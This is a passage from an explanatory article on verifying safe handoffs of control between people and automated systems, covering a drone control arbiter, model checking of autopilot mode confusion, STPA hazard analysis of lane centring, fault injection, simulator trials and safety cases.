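A designer has to check the properties together, because a useless system can satisfy some of them individually. A drone that never grants control satisfies the one-holder rule, and a drone that rejects everyone who asks for control still answers every request.

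The last rule has to accept "unknown" as a correct reading, since no display can stay up to date while its link is dead.

### Two stations and one button

Suppose stations A and B can both fly a drone, and each has a "take control" button. Pressing it sends a request to an arbiter on the drone, which immediately switches control and notifies both stations. Each station's display changes when its notice arrives. Messages can take any length of time to arrive.

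If A has control and B's pilot presses the button once, the system has six possible states:

| State | Messages on their way | The drone obeys | A's display | B's display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | In control | Not in control |
| 2 | B's request | A | In control | Not in control |
| 3 | Notices to A and B | B | In control | Not in control |
| 4 | Notice to B | B | Not in control | Not in control |
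| 5 | Notice to A | B | **In control** | **In control** |
| 6 | None | B | Not in control | In control |

The system reaches state 5 when the notice to B arrives before the notice to A. The drone obeys only B, but A's pilot cannot know this and may keep trying to fly it.

An obvious repair is to make the arbiter ask A to release control first. A's display changes, then A's station confirms, and the arbiter waits for that confirmation before switching to B and sending B a grant. If the button is pressed only once, the two displays can no longer both read "in control" at the same time.

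But A's pilot has a button too, and if she uses it at the wrong moment, the repaired design fails:

1. B's pilot presses the button. A lets go, and the arbiter sends B a grant, which gets delayed.
2. A's pilot presses her button to take control back, so the arbiter asks B to let go.
3. This message overtakes the grant. B's display still reads "not in control", so B's station confirms at once that it has let go.
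4. The arbiter grants control to A, and A's display changes to "in control".
5. The delayed grant reaches B, and B's display changes to "in control" as well.

Numbering each grant prevents this sequence. If B's grant is number 42, the arbiter sends B a request to release grant 42, and B's station records the release. When the delayed grant arrives, the station discards it.

The arbiter issues a new number only after a station has released the previous one, and a station never shows "in control" for a number it has released. So only the newest grant can make a station show "in control", and that grant belongs to one station. This holds even if the link delays, repeats, reorders or loses messages.

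The design still fails the answered-request rule because, if A's confirmation gets lost, the arbiter waits forever and B never gets a reply. A lease on A's control would limit the wait.

### Searching every state

A reviewer could easily miss the five-step sequence, because it involves two button presses and a message that overtakes another. *Model checking* finds such sequences automatically. The software starts from the initial state, tries every event that could happen next, and records each new state. It repeats this from every recorded state until it finds one that breaks a rule or no new states are left. If it finds a violation, it prints the events that led there.

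The difficulty is that the number of states can double with each yes-or-no fact added to the model, so 25 such facts can produce more than 33 million states. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) called searches of tens of millions of states already routine, but larger systems need a simpler model.

Leaving detail out of a model can be safe if the model still allows everything the real system can do. The two-station model lets a message take any amount of time, so a design that never has two holders in the model won't have two on a real link, where the range of delays is narrower.

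Engineers can check the short-gap rule only if the model also has clocks. *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* (2025) describes UPPAAL, a model checker that adds clocks to the states so that engineers can check deadlines as well as the order of events.

### A pilot's picture of the autopilot

Rushby used model checking to look for mode confusion. He described the autopilot as one set of states and the pilot's idea of it as another, ran both through the same events, and searched for a sequence after which the two no longer matched.

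His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews each flew a two-hour mission in a simulator. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function to stop the climb there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as they flew through it. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

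The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable was that "ALT" had disappeared from a panel, much as it did on Flight 401.

In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) drew one diagram of how the pilot expects the autopilot to behave and another of how it actually behaves. The pilot's diagram has three states: altitude capture is active, capture is not active, or the aircraft is holding its altitude. The autopilot's diagram has a fourth, in which the aircraft is already levelling off. Four events are enough to produce a mismatch: the pilot selects a rate of climb, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb again. The pilot then expects the aircraft to level off, but it keeps climbing.

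Rushby's search found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. A crew had already run into this surprise, so the result confirms that the method can find a real one, but it wasn't a new discovery. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, and Everett Palmer, the NASA researcher who reported the incident, had already traced the cause by hand and proposed a repair.

The search was more useful on the repaired design. It showed that a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would now cancel the capture without expecting to. Rushby fixed that and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time after the aircraft had begun to level off, the function disarmed but the aircraft kept levelling off. After one more change, the search covered all seven remaining states and found no error. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects,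 but they had not reported these mismatches in their manual analysis. Nobody confirmed the mismatches in an aircraft, and Rushby says he doesn't know how closely his model matches the real autopilot.

He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose memory of the capture function could flip at any moment. This produced many errors. The errors in the pilot's actions disappeared once he added a light showing whether the function was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action, which a crew preoccupied with a burned-out bulb may not do.

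Rushby suggests testing a pilot's idea of one Airbus model against the behaviour of another, and the same comparison would work for cars. For example, the expectations of a driver who is used to lane centring that resumes after she steers could be tested against a car in which it stays off. Her expectation and the car's behaviour would differ once she had switched the system on, tugged the wheel and let go.

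### Looking for unsafe commands

Model checking needs a precise model, which may not exist early in a project. Leveson's *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can start from a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no part has failed.

Analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could cause harm. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways, all of which can occur in a handoff:

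| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone needs to give it but doesn't | Nobody on the McCain's bridge presses the override button in the first two minutes |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The pilot at Nogales switches consoles with the lever set to "fuel off" |
| It comes too early or too late | A car releases the steering before the driver has taken hold |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An autopilot stops holding altitude before a pilot has taken over |

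The analysts then look for causes. According to the notes, a common one is that the controller has an incorrect model of the system it controls.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied STPA to a generic lane-centring system for NHTSA. They examined six commands and found 48 ways in which these could be unsafe:

| Who gives the command | Command | Unsafe cases |
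|---|---|---|
| Automation | Adjust the car's position in the lane | 11 |
| Automation | Switch itself on | 6 |
| Automation | Switch itself off or pause | 10 |
| Driver | Switch the automation on | 9 |
| Driver | Switch the automation off | 9 |
| Driver | Resume steering | 3 |

Of the 48 cases, 11 concern the steering itself and 37 concern changes in who is steering. The count doesn't show how likely or serious each case is.

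In one of them, a safety feature switches the system off when it detects that the driver isn't paying attention, which may leave nobody steering.

Becker and colleagues also rated how strictly engineers should guard against each hazard, using the car industry's scale from A to D. For an improper transition between the driver and a level 2 system, they chose B if the design keeps the driver engaged and D, the strictest, if it doesn't. In the studies they cite, a distracted driver's response time ranged from 0.7 seconds, for a first steering movement after a warning, to about 10 seconds, for attention to return to the road. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 17.5 metres in the shorter time and 250 metres in the longer.

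Using STPA, the analysts identified a separate hazard in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. Their other method, a function-by-function review, did not list it separately. They then treated it as part of "improper transition of control", a category that also includes automation that fails to release control. It would be safer to keep these two hazards apart because they need nearly opposite remedies. Making the automation release control more readily could reduce the risk that it holds on too long but increase the risk that nobody is steering.

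Standard STPA needs some adapting when several controllers act together. In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) argue that the STPA diagram has to show the driver differently when she shares the steering with the automation, because she both supervises it and turns the same wheel. In his MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) examines combinations of commands from several controllers, including gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority. When he applied this method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, he found causes of danger that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

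### Recent proofs

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) proves that a handover between two automatic controllers is safe. The system can sense only the area around it and needs a new safety controller as that area changes. The new controller takes over if it can keep the system safe from the system's current position; otherwise, the old one continues. The proof shows that at least one safe action is always available either way. ICAO similarly requires that the old station be able to keep control if a drone handover fails.

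The proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, so it doesn't apply to most traffic. It also doesn't cover cases where a person is slow to respond.

Other researchers calculate how likely a failure is, instead of only whether it can happen. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) computes the chance that a vehicle fails from a given starting situation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) checks the logic and timing of a robot that patrols a site with radiation, then adds a second model for random events that the logical check leaves out, such as collisions and radiation spikes.

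Neither work studies a handoff to a person, but the same calculation applies to one. The repaired two-station handoff needs four messages: the request, the instruction to let go, the confirmation and the grant. If the link loses one message in a hundred at random and nobody resends the lost ones, the chance that all four arrive is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, so roughly one handoff in 25 would get stuck.

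Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem on when a switch is worthwhile doesn't help check a handoff design, because it assumes the switch happens correctly.

### What the models miss

The McCain's steering would probably have passed all four checks, because the screens were correct but the crew didn't take in what they showed.

A model can include a person who never looks at the display, but only if the modeler thinks to add one. Rushby points out that his method doesn't cover a pilot who struggles to recall how the system works or has too much to attend to. *FleetScape* (2026), on supervising drone fleets, counts changes of control among the most mentally demanding moments of the job. It describes people who have been out of the task too long to step in promptly. This problem won't show up in a model whose operator always responds on time.

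Models also leave out faults that nobody expected. When the Air Force lost a Predator in March 2016, the link carried commands to the aircraft but no reports back. A model in which the link either works or doesn't would not include that state. A model of who has control would not reveal the idle throttle either, unless it also included each console's settings.

A result of "no error found" therefore applies only to the model. The programmers may also have made a mistake when turning the design into software.

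### Breaking things on purpose

In *fault injection*, testers deliberately cause faults in the real equipment or a realistic simulation of it. This can expose differences between the model and the product.

Becker and colleagues suggest faults to introduce in two handoff tests. In one, the driver tries to switch lane centring off while testers corrupt the memory that stores the system's current mode or break the connection to the steering-wheel sensor. The system should still let her take over. In the other, the driver isn't paying attention, and testers delay the signal that starts the dashboard's countdown to a handoff. The car should keep steering until she is ready.

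They also suggest cutting the power to the lane-centring computer in that second test. A car with only one such computer can't keep steering without it, so it would need a backup to pass. This is useful to know before the design is final.

For the two-station drone, testers should delay, repeat, reorder and drop each type of message, block the link in only one direction, freeze each station in turn, and restart the arbiter halfway through a handoff. The five-step sequence from the model is a good test case because it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

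### Putting people in the simulator

Simulator trials show what people do when they have to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews the three main measures in takeover research: how long the driver takes, how much time the situation allows, and how well she drives afterwards. All three matter, because a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into the next lane. *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, from the German road research institute BASt, draws on 38 papers to study how the situation affects takeover performance in level 3 cars at up to 60 km/h.

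Trials can cover only a small part of what might happen. The NASA crews flew 44 hours between them, and the researchers observed five altitude deviations. For rarer errors, a rule of thumb shows how many trials are necessary. If *n* independent handoffs produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence:

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 faultless handoffs, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless handoffs, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Researchers also learn less from ten handoffs by one driver than from one handoff by each of ten drivers, because a driver who repeats the task gets used to it.

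Researchers can use their time better by combining methods. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) paired an exhaustive search with simulation to look for automation surprises. Researchers could likewise use a search to find the sequences most worth testing with real pilots.

### Operating logs and the safety argument

Once a system is in service, its logs can reveal errors too rare to show up in simulator tests. Air France learned how often its 777 pilots made dual inputs only by searching its flight data. For handoffs, the machine should record every request, grant, refusal, release and override, and when each display changed. Regulation 157 allows timestamps with one-second resolution, which is too coarse to measure a 200-millisecond gap.

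Engineers can also use the logs to test the model, which should allow every recorded sequence. If it doesn't, either the software has a fault or the model is incomplete, and they can find out which before the problem causes an accident.

A *safety case* brings this evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Monkhouse developed a template for driving tasks that a person and the automation share. For a handoff, the argument would need at least these measurements:

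| Claim | Measurement | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers never act as holder at once | Longest overlap under any combination of delays and faults, which should be zero | Model checking, fault injection |
| Control never stays unclaimed for too long | Longest gap, compared with the time to the nearest hazard | Timed model, fault injection |
| Displays are correct | Longest delay between a change in the arbiter's record and each display | Fault injection, logs |
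| People know who is in control | Share who can say correctly when asked without warning, and how long the others take to notice | Simulator trials |
| People can take over in time | Times of the slowest drivers or pilots, and how well they steer afterwards | Simulator trials |
| The fallback works when nobody responds | Share of unanswered requests that end safely | Fault injection, logs |
| Failures are rare in service | Contested and unclaimed control per 1,000 handoffs, including cases without an accident | Logs |

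The measurements apply only to the version the engineers tested. In Rushby's example, repairing the autopilot removed one surprise and introduced another, so even a small change to the handoff calls for a new search and a repeat of the tests it could affect.
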